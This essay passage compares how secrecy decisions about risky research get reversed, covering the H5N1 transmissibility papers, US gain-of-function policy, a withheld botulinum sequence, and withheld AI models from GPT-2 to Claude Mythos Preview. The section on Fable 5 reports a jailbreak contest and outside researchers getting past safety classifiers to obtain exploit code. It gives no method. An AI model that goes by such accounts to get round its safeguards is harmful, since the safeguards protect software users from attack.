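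### Two recommendations in four months

H5N1 mostly infects birds but is very dangerous to people who catch it. In 2011 two teams reported making forms of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted his team's paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted his to *Nature*. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had paid for both studies.

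The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert committee that advises the US government, reviewed the papers. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals publish the findings without the details that could help someone repeat the experiments. NIH (2012) described this advice as non-binding, but neither journal had published by 19 January. The board still wanted the main finding published. Before this research, nobody had known whether H5N1 could evolve to spread among mammals, and health officials needed the warning.

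At the end of March 2012 the board reversed itself. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. Three weeks later the director of NIH announced that he and the health secretary agreed (Collins, *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, 2012). The Dutch government was still reviewing Fouchier's work separately. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

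### Why the board changed its mind

The board was now reading revised versions of the papers. The authors had made the revisions after a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February, where they presented unpublished data and clarified their findings. After reading the new versions, most board members concluded that the information was "not immediately enabling". The mutations described did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air.

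The board also learned of new field data suggesting that knowing the mutations could help people who monitor wild strains. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reports that Kawaoka credited the reversal to a better understanding of this benefit, and that the WHO had already advised publishing both papers in full. But CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* notes that the board's statement did not elaborate on the new evidence. Some of it was unpublished, and some came from a classified briefing, so outsiders could check only part of the case for openness.

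Redaction also posed a practical problem, because health officials in countries where the virus circulated might need the missing details, and no secure system existed for sending them only to people with a legitimate need. The board said that setting one up raised complex questions, many of them legal. It did not list the lack of a system among its reasons for publishing, but without one, the obvious compromise of redacting the papers and sharing the details selectively was unavailable. Members also worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding information with health benefits and would cooperate less on pandemic preparation.

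A new policy may have made the decision easier too. The day before the board announced its reversal, the government began requiring agencies to routinely review the risks of research they funded on 15 pathogens and toxins, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. Board members had long argued for catching dangerous research before anyone did it, and they could now expect that to happen more often.

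This largely fits the argument for withholding as a reversible precaution, since the delay produced information that led to release. The board kept one limit, that Fouchier's paper should not include anything that would enable someone to build a highly lethal virus that spreads between mammals through the air.

### The six who voted no

The new evidence had changed most members' minds, but the six dissenters, a third of the board, still thought the revised manuscript was dangerous. They thought Fouchier's data were "immediately and directly enabling" and that his modified viruses appeared to be as harmful as the natural strain. They also doubted the benefits, because viruses in the wild might evolve differently from those in a laboratory and existing surveillance was too weak to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

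Both sides agreed that the government needed a way to share sensitive findings selectively. The board expected that results unfit for wide release would emerge "in the very near future" and urged the government to act quickly.

Michael Osterholm, a board member who directs the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, CIDRAP, thought this problem was still unsolved in January 2013. He told CIDRAP's news service that scientists and health leaders had not exhausted the possible ways of limiting key details to those who needed them (*Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends*, 2013). He supported the research and trusted both teams, but he worried about who else would use the published methods, saying, "All we have to do is be wrong once." He was concerned about terrorists, but also about vaccine companies and universities with weaker safety precautions.

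### A 60-day pause that lasted a year

In January 2012, with the papers still on hold, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in some of their experiments. The pause covered work that makes highly dangerous bird flu viruses spread more easily among mammals, and any experiments with H5N1 viruses already known to spread between ferrets. It lasted until 23 January 2013, about six times as long as planned.

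Both papers came out during the pause. For its last seven months, anyone could read how the two teams had done their experiments, but the researchers best equipped to repeat them had promised not to. The pause outlasted the publication ban, although the two had started within weeks of each other and over the same work.

Forty scientists signed the letter that ended the pause. They said the pause had achieved its aims in some countries and was close to doing so in others, and that work could resume wherever governments had suitable rules. The United States and Japan did not yet have them. Fouchier planned to restart within weeks the part of his research that NIH did not fund. But Kawaoka had to wait for American guidelines, even though Anthony Fauci, who ran NIH's infectious disease institute, insisted that "the government doesn't have a moratorium", according to Science News' *H5N1 influenza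 research moratorium ends*.

Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the end of the pause "premature and irresponsible" because nobody had independently assessed the risks and benefits. *Nature* agreed in an editorial that an independent assessment was lacking, though it credited the pause with prompting closer scrutiny of the claimed health benefits. The researchers who ended the pause wanted to get back to work, whereas the board that recommended publishing the papers had no stake in them.

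### US policy from 2014 to 2026

Gain-of-function research alters an infectious agent in ways that can make it spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new hosts. The US government issued new rules for research on H5N1 and other agents in February 2013 (Yandell, *Regulating Dangerous Research*). In October 2014, the Obama administration suspended funding for some gain-of-function studies. NIH lifted that suspension in December 2017 but added an extra review for proposals to make viruses more dangerous (*Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding*, 2017).

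The COVID-19 pandemic and concern over American funding for bat virus studies in Wuhan led to another revision. In May 2024 the White House announced rules that would send more experiments to special review, though fewer than it had proposed the year before, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the government's policy, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that he would give the new one an A minus, but he was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky research.

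Those rules did not take effect on 6 May 2025 as planned. The day before, an executive order from President Trump directed the White House science office to revise or replace them within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. NIH responded by ending support for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspending support for all other dangerous gain-of-function research. The science office missed its deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as a contractor for NIH, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay.

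The replacement came in July 2026, more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work that seeks, achieves or substantially risks any of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more transmissible, if the work could also have serious consequences for society. Work that merely could lead to such an outcome is eligible for funding only after an independent body reviews it and confirms that the ban does not cover it. Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a foreign entity on the government's list of concern.

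The suspension that began in May 2025 continues until agencies have issued guidance and the review body exists. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) set deadlines of 90 days for the review body and 120 days for the guidance, which fell in mid-October and mid-November. Meeting them would have ended the suspension after about eighteen months. But another passage of the policy allows agencies 180 days for their guidance, so the suspension could last into January 2027 even if agencies meet that deadline.

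Scientists disagreed about how much research the policy would stop. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy's broad categories could impede the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Lipsitch thought the policy could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

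### A ratchet or a pendulum?

If policy on this research is a ratchet, each round of restriction should leave more control in place than before. If it is a pendulum, restrictions should tighten after a scare and then relax to about where they were.

| Stop | How it ends | What researchers face afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause, January 2012 | Researchers ended it after a year | New US rules in February 2013 |
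| Funding pause, October 2014 | NIH lifted it in December 2017 | An extra review before funding |
| Funding suspension, May 2025 | Agencies must issue guidance and set up a review body | A ban on the most dangerous work, and independent review of borderline work |

Oversight seems only to tighten. After each pause, researchers had to meet new requirements, and the scope of the rules has also grown. The 2012 policy covered a list of 15 agents, whereas the 2026 policy abandons lists and applies to research based on what it could lead to. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes this change as central. In a smaller example from October 2026, NIH revived a network for studying emerging diseases but banned it from looking for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers said the ban conflicted with the network's mission, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives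 Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026).

Permission to do the research has changed repeatedly. Researchers stopped, resumed, lost their funding, regained it and lost it again. Party politics does not explain these changes well, because the first Trump administration ended one funding pause and the second imposed another. The 2026 policy must be reviewed at least every four years, which gives a later government a chance to loosen it.

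Three rounds are not many, and the COVID-19 pandemic, which killed millions of people, came between the second and the third. The latest tightening may therefore be a response to the pandemic rather than a sign that controls on research tend to grow. Rules that kept tightening through a long period without a new scare would be better evidence of that tendency.

The 2026 policy could also lead to secrecy decisions being made before papers are written. In 2011 the argument over H5N1 began after the papers were written, when their authors wanted to publish. The new policy requires researchers seeking money for borderline work to submit a plan, which can include disclosure to publishers before they submit a manuscript and limits on sharing information. The policy's definition of serious consequences explicitly allows for information hazards. The board asked for earlier attention to these risks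 in 2012, and there are good reasons for it. But if a researcher accepts limits on publication as a condition of funding, journals and other scientists may never learn that there was anything to argue about. The review body must report on its recommendations every year, leaving out details that could compromise security.

### The recombinant DNA pause of 1974

Recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, is the usual example of scientists restricting their own work and then loosening the restrictions. In July 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to hold off on certain experiments until they understood the hazards. In February 1975, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to let most of the work go ahead, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. NIH turned this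 approach into guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them in 1978 and again in the early 1980s.

Berg's group paused research and announced its worries in public, so this was a moratorium rather than a secrecy decision. It is still a useful comparison for the gain-of-function pauses because the rules got looser as scientists gained experience. Many laboratories used the technique for years without the feared accidents.

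Gain-of-function researchers can't easily produce the same kind of evidence. Fauci said that only four or five groups were doing the disputed bird flu work when the 2012 pause began. If a laboratory has probability p of an accident each year, the chance of no accidents in n laboratory-years is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives a rough upper limit for p of 3/n. Five groups working for ten years without an accident would therefore only show that the risk was probably below 6% a year for each group, which is too high to be reassuring if an accident could start a pandemic. A hypothetical thousand laboratories working for five years without an accident would lower the limit to 0.06%, so a widely used technique can build up a much stronger safety record than a rare one.

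Despite the loosening, NIH's guidelines were still in force in 2026, half a century after NIH introduced them. In August, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would reduce administrative requirements for low-risk research but cover all biomedical laboratory work with biohazards, including natural pathogens and toxins. According to a comparison by NIH (2026), institutions would no longer file annual updates on their biosafety committees but would need NIH to approve a written assurance of compliance every four years.

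### The botulinum sequence that nobody owned

In 2013, Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health withheld the sequence of a botulinum toxin it had found in a sample from a sick baby. This was a true secrecy decision, and it took much longer to resolve than the dispute over the H5N1 papers. The secrecy was meant to last only until an effective antitoxin existed, according to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*.

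It was unclear who had decided to withhold the sequence. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014) reported that the department told the press that federal agencies had wanted it kept secret, then admitted that this was wrong. The editors of *The Journal of Infectious Diseases*, which had agreed to Arnon's request to leave the sequence out, said they had expected him to share the strain and the data with reputable scientists. One of the paper's reviewers had urged the team to wait a year or two, until countermeasures were available, and then publish everything. But nobody set a date or had the job of checking whether it was time to publish.

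Meanwhile, the people who could have tested the danger were waiting for the bacterium. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked Arnon for it in 2011 and received it in January 2014. Researchers in Germany and Wisconsin also asked for the sequence or the strain and got neither. An Army scientist who knew Arnon said Arnon did not want anyone to accuse him of releasing information that later harmed the United States. Arnon seems to have been entirely sincere, but he had the same fear of blame that Moynihan's Commission found among officials.

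GBH's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (December 2014) reported that the national stockpile already held the antitoxin that worked in the CDC's tests. The condition for ending the secrecy had therefore been met from the start, but nobody could find this out without access to the strain. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC's botulism laboratory, guessed that the California team had tested an older, weaker military antitoxin.

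Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration published the sequence the same month, fourteen months after the original paper. They knew of the CDC's early results, according to CIDRAP, but had to work out the sequence again because Arnon's team had not released its own. Strictly, this was a discovery by someone else rather than a reversal. But the department said it had transferred governance of the strain to the federal government, so the release could count as a reversal if the government is considered the holder from then on.

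Paul Keim, a former chair of the NSABB, praised the California team for taking the risk seriously and the journal for publishing a warning without the sequence. But he thought the team could have shared the sequence confidentially with qualified laboratories. He proposed that a neutral third party hold such data in future, or that a sunset clause require its eventual release. Osterholm had complained about the lack of such a system roughly a year before Arnon's paper came out in print, and the government had still not built one.

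### What made release possible

In both publication disputes, outsiders knew what was missing. Flu researchers could argue over the omitted methods, and botulism researchers could ask for the sequence by name. But outsiders will know what is missing in any public dispute, and knowing isn't enough to get it released. Outsiders have known since 2023 what OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 report, and OpenAI still hasn't released that information.

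The two cases differ more clearly in who had to decide. For H5N1, a specific board had made the recommendation. The government reconvened it to consider new information, and the head of NIH and the health secretary publicly took a position on its answer. Both papers were out about six months after the first recommendation. With the botulinum sequence, the department, the journal and the federal agencies each had some influence, but none of them had to reconsider the question, and the secrecy lasted more than twice as long. Two cases can't prove that responsibility for the decision made the difference, especially since Fouchier and Kawaoka were eager to publish and Arnon was not.

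The kind of evidence available also mattered. A laboratory can test whether an antitoxin neutralises a toxin, and the result left little to dispute. The board had to vote on whether the H5N1 papers would help an attacker more than they would help health officials, because that was a matter of judgement. It is harder still to judge whether gain-of-function research as a whole is worth the risk, since the answer depends on rare accidents and on benefits that may take decades to appear. That is probably one reason the government has revised its policy on the research so many times, while nobody has had to revisit the decision to publish the papers.

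## What became of GPT-2 and the AI models withheld after it

A government board advised withholding details of the bird flu research and later reversed its advice. OpenAI had no such board to answer to when it withheld GPT-2. It made the decision itself, chose what evidence to collect and judged when it had enough.

### What OpenAI withheld in February 2019

GPT-2 is a language model, a program trained to predict the next word in a text. OpenAI trained it on eight million web pages, and the full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Given a prompt about a familiar subject such as Brexit, it wrote a reasonable continuation about half the time. It did worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes described physically impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

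OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it said it was publishing a paper, a much smaller model and the code for generating text, but not the full model's weights, the training code or the dataset. It feared that people would use large language models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale, including fake news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing.

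OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right and that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give everyone else time to discuss the consequences. It also promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months, which set a date for review but didn't commit OpenAI to releasing anything.

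### Four releases in nine months

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in February, it did not say it would ever release the full version. It adopted staged release in May. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described this as a change from OpenAI's earlier stance. OpenAI later wrote that it had kept to its "original staged release plan", but it had announced that plan three months after withholding the model.

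The small model from February had 124 million parameters. OpenAI released one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November.

In May OpenAI also published about 250,000 samples of text from each of the four sizes, so that researchers without the full model could work on detecting its output. It gave the two largest versions to selected partners, and by August it had four research partners. Cornell University was studying whether the text fooled people, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was studying how terrorists and extremists might use it. The University of Oregon was testing for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was studying whether software could still detect the text after someone had retrained the model on a specialised subject.

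In findings published in August, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*, although a person had picked out some of GPT-2's better samples. OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models. It still released the 774-million-parameter model and planned to release the full version in a few months, unless a partner's findings or evidence of misuse changed its mind.

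OpenAI also lacked a reliable way to detect GPT-2's output. It thought a useful detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, and existing methods reached only the low to mid-90s. By November, OpenAI had built one that caught about 95% of the full model's output, but it still considered that rate too low for a detector used alone.

People wrote most of the text online in 2019, so even a detector with 95% accuracy could flag more human posts than machine-written ones. Suppose a website receives 100,000 posts, 1,000 of them machine-written, and a detector is equally accurate on both kinds. At 95% accuracy, it flags 950 machine-written posts and 4,950 human ones, so 84% of the flagged posts were written by people. At 99.9% accuracy, it flags 999 machine-written posts and 99 human ones, and that share falls to 9%.

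In November OpenAI published the full model's weights with this detector, although it knew that the detector could help people evade detection. It had published a subset of the withheld training text in May, but its November announcement did not include the rest.

### Evidence, replication or the plan?

OpenAI could cite evidence, other groups' replications and its own plan as reasons for the final release. The evidence about misuse was mixed. Middlebury's researchers had tested GPT-2 on white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism, and shown that extremists could retrain it to write propaganda. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but the public had only had the smaller models, and OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely as the text became more coherent.

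OpenAI also considered a Cornell survey that asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter model 6.07. The small difference between the two largest models made OpenAI more inclined to release the full version.

That reasoning has a weakness in a staged release, because the developer compares each new model with one it has already released, and each step can look small even when the total increase is large. The score rose by 0.84 between the May and November models, but in November OpenAI had to justify only the final 0.19.

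OpenAI had said since May that it was considering the likelihood of replication in its release decisions. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate of Brown University, had recreated GPT-2 as open-source software. Some researchers told MIT Technology Review that these efforts had made OpenAI's secrecy pointless.

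OpenAI's release plan probably explains the timing best. OpenAI released the full model about when it had said it would, and the larger models that others had released since August apparently did not make it hurry. The partners' evidence served more as a possible reason to stop the release, which OpenAI had reserved the right to do in August but never did.

It is hard to know whether OpenAI would have kept to the plan if nobody had been able to copy GPT-2. Because others had replicated the model, OpenAI gave up little by completing the plan that determined people couldn't get elsewhere.

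### Was the danger overstated?

A day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that most academics in the field had reacted badly. They claimed that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get media attention.

The later record partly supports critics of the decision to withhold GPT-2. OpenAI found no clear misuse in nine months, and Altman later called the worry misplaced. But a precaution can be reasonable even if it turns out to be unnecessary. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision partly by arguing that developers needed to start considering how people might misuse their models, an argument that would hold even if GPT-2 itself was harmless.

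Cohen argued that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for identifying their own output. OpenAI's research partly supported him, since training a detector on larger models' text made it more accurate. The samples OpenAI had published in May reduced the harm to work on countermeasures, but they didn't help researchers who wanted to retrain the model and see what changed.

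Others cared less about GPT-2 than about the precedent it set. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release had not been particularly useful for GPT-2, which was easy to replicate, but might be useful for later models. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said the field would need many precedents for handling high-stakes research and had to start setting them.

### GPT-3 and the return of open weights

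OpenAI did not follow that example with its next model, GPT-3, which it announced in 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI offered it only through a paid service, a form of structured access, and never scheduled a release of the weights. It explained that revenue from the service would help pay for research, that most organisations would struggle to run such a large model, and that it could cut off people who misused it.

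OpenAI at first admitted users to its GPT-3 service from a waiting list, which it dropped in November 2021, citing progress on safety. Any developer in a supported country could then use GPT-3, but nobody could inspect or modify the weights without OpenAI's permission. A good service also reduces the demand for weights, because most people only want to use the model, and the researchers who need the weights are a much smaller group that is easier to ignore.

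OpenAI next published the weights of a language model in August 2025, almost six years after the full GPT-2. It released two models under the name gpt-oss, the larger with about 120 billion parameters.

With the new model, OpenAI partly reversed its policy, going from publishing no language model weights to publishing some while keeping its best models closed. The release did not reverse the decision on GPT-3, because it was a different model. If releasing a different model counted as a reversal, a company could cancel any secrecy decision by publishing an unrelated product. OpenAI was also still withholding the technical details it had left out of its GPT-4 report.

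The gpt-oss models also weaken the case for withholding GPT-3. They are much more capable than GPT-3, and anyone can download them, so it is hard to see what further harm GPT-3's weights could do. The weights have also lost most of their commercial value with age. OpenAI does not appear to have published them or given a recent reason for withholding them. This looks like entrenchment, though perhaps harmless, because few people still want the model.

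### Claude Mythos Preview

The most prominent withheld model since GPT-2 is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted because of its hacking abilities. The public learned of it about two weeks early, when Anthropic accidentally leaked a draft announcement through a misconfigured publishing system, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's official announcement of 7 April, reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations,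 so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

It also withheld the details of many flaws but published a cryptographic hash of each description. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it is practically impossible to work out the text from the code. Anthropic promised to reveal the specifics of each flaw once a fix was in place. When it publishes a description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had written the same words in April. The hashes also let outsiders count the withheld descriptions.

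Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview itself to the public. It aimed to make models of the same class widely available once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs, and it intended to test those safeguards on a less capable model first. It set no date for wider release but promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and which flaws had been fixed.

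Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company assesses and manages severe risks from its models, would not have forced it to reconsider its decision to restrict Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports tests of the model, explains in a footnote that the policy had not required the restriction.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

At the end of April, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend Mythos access to 120 companies, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The reported objection was a lack of computing power. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing new partners with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

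On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and announced that its safeguards were now strong enough. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which replaced Mythos Preview for the selected partners. But Fable 5's conversations are checked by separate AI systems, called classifiers, which detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities, and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

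Anthropic's statements of 2 June and 9 June are hard to reconcile. The company had doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before launch, so it clearly knew a release was near. It may not have considered the safeguards finished until the last tests came in. It may also have settled for less precise classifiers than it wanted, since it admitted making them too broad in order to release the model quickly.

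Outside testing makes the second announcement more credible. In a public contest that offered rewards for ways around the safeguards, participants spent more than 1,000 hours trying but found no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one during a brief test.

### The government's 18-day restriction

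On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it shut down both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the order came from the Commerce Department.

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter had not explained the security concern in any detail. The company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It argued that one narrow weakness should not be enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that every developer's models had such weaknesses.

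The concern came from researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is Anthropic's account of the next two and a half weeks. The company tested eight other models, including rivals' models and older ones of its own, and all eight could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless requests than before.

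The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

This reversal was quick, but it is unclear how much the evidence influenced it. According to Anthropic, the technique had exposed no capability that weaker models lacked, which would have been a reason to lift the order even without a new classifier. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to help test them and computing power for joint research. As with the pauses in virus research, new obligations remained after the restriction ended.

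### What Anthropic has released and what it still withholds

Anthropic has kept the two versions separate since then. When it released Fable 5.1 to the public, it limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In October it opened a larger programme with three levels of access and let security professionals apply. On 9 November it released Fable 5.2 to all users and invited organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

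At launch, Fable 5's safeguards handed most biology and chemistry questions to a weaker model. Anthropic later changed the biology safeguards to stop far fewer harmless requests, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*. Fable 5.2 still hands many questions about hacking and biology to a weaker model.

By the strict definition, Anthropic has only partly reversed its decision. It never made Mythos Preview generally available, and the hacking abilities that led it to withhold the model remain restricted to approved users. But within nine weeks, the public got a comparable model without those abilities. In *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Axios noted how quickly Anthropic had gone from judging all existing safeguards insufficient to releasing a public version.

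This is the best example among AI models of withholding as a reversible precaution. Anthropic named a condition for wider release, worked to meet it and then released the model. The main weakness is that Anthropic both set the condition and decided when it was met, though outsiders tested the result.

As with GPT-2, some critics alleged hype. Platformer's columnist, who disclosed that his fiancé worked at Anthropic, acknowledged that laboratories' warnings about their own products can look like marketing, and he asked outside experts for their views. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, called Project Glasswing "a big deal, and really necessary". He expected that within about six months, open-weight models would match the best closed ones at finding flaws. Most of the others who agreed with him worked for companies in the project.

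The charge is weaker for Mythos Preview than for GPT-2 because outsiders could check some of the danger. Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD that others could verify, and the maintainers patched it. In 2019 OpenAI could show only that GPT-2 wrote convincing text, and had to guess whether anyone would use it to cause harm.

Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons for the delay. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output. Fable 5 cost less than half as much, and Anthropic still rationed it on subscription plans because it was unsure it could meet demand. A company short of computing power gives up less by withholding an expensive model. But limited capacity would not explain why Anthropic kept restricting Mythos while selling Fable, since they are the same model.

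### Models that attracted less attention

Other developers followed OpenAI's lead in 2019. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a model that wrote fake news and could help detect it, but at first withheld its large versions. The institute adopted a staged release like OpenAI's. Its chief executive, Oren Etzioni, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted."

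AI21 Labs also released only a smaller version of its text generator, HAIM, noting that it was the same size as the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 a few months later, which gave AI21 an obvious occasion to reconsider. AI21 moved on to other models instead and does not seem to have released the larger HAIM.

Voice-cloning models have had a similar history. Meta announced Voicebox in June 2023 but withheld the model and its code, citing the risk of misuse. Voicebox could imitate a voice from a two-second recording. Meta published a paper and described a classifier that could distinguish Voicebox's speech from real speech, but it set no date for reconsidering. Meta later demonstrated a successor, Audiobox, but there is no sign that it ever released Voicebox.

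In March 2024, OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, which imitates a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI gave it to a small group of partners, who had to get the speaker's consent, and said it would use the results of these trials to decide whether and how to offer the system more widely. A year later, it was still limited to selected partners.

The start-up ElevenLabs began selling voice cloning to the public in early 2023, before Meta announced Voicebox or OpenAI announced Voice Engine. Scammers could therefore clone voices without either model, though withholding the two may have kept better or cheaper tools from them. Neither Meta nor OpenAI published a review of its decision in light of this.

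### What so small a sample can show

The table covers decisions by developers, plus the government's order on Fable 5. Times show how long it took to reach the outcome shown, or how long the model has gone without release so far.

| Model | Stated reason | Review trigger | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Fake news, impersonation, spam | Promise to discuss the strategy in six months | Full weights published | Nine months |
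| Grover, large versions, May 2019 | Fake news | Staged release | Still withheld in August 2019 | About three months at that point |
| HAIM, larger version, 2019 | Keeping to the size of public rivals | None announced | No known release | About seven years so far |
| GPT-3, weights, 2020 | Misuse, cost of running it, revenue | None announced | Public service, but no known release of weights | Six years so far |
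| Voicebox, June 2023 | Misuse | None announced | No known release | Over three years so far |
| Voice Engine, March 2024 | Misuse of cloned voices | Results of small trials, no date | Still limited to partners a year later | At least a year |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Hacking | New safeguards, no date | Comparable model released with safeguards | Nine weeks |
| Fable 5, June 2026 (US government) | A way around its safeguards | None announced | Access restored with a new classifier | 19 days |

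Developers made six of these decisions, not counting the one on Grover, which was still partway through a staged release in August 2019. Only the GPT-2 decision is known to have ended with the developer publishing the withheld weights. If the six were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true share of reversals would run from 0.4% to 64%, which is too wide to be of much use. They aren't a random sample, though, and OpenAI alone made three of them.

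This list covers only well-known cases in which developers announced what they were withholding, so it probably makes reversal look more common than it is.

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model over fears of misuse, then published it within a year. It went on withholding GPT-3's weights long after both the danger of releasing them and their commercial value had largely gone. These two cases are enough to show that secrecy decisions are sometimes reversed, and that they can outlast the reasons for them.

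The table also offers weak evidence that review triggers help, since OpenAI had promised to revisit its decision on GPT-2 and Anthropic had named a condition for releasing models like Mythos Preview. But both companies were eager for people to use or study those models and had staff working on how to release them. Meta had less reason to return to Voicebox once that model had a successor. A company is more likely to set a trigger for a model it already hopes to release, so the trigger may reflect that hope rather than cause the release.

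## What became of AI safety groups' policies of keeping results private

OpenAI and Anthropic withheld particular models, but some AI safety groups have kept their research private by default, releasing a result only if someone decides to. The best-documented example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded in 2000. By 2018 it was working mainly on AI alignment, the problem of making advanced AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

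MIRI had no AI product to protect, so commercial competition is unlikely to explain its secrecy. That makes its history more useful for judging whether results withheld out of caution are eventually released or stay secret by default.

### Why MIRI stopped publishing by default

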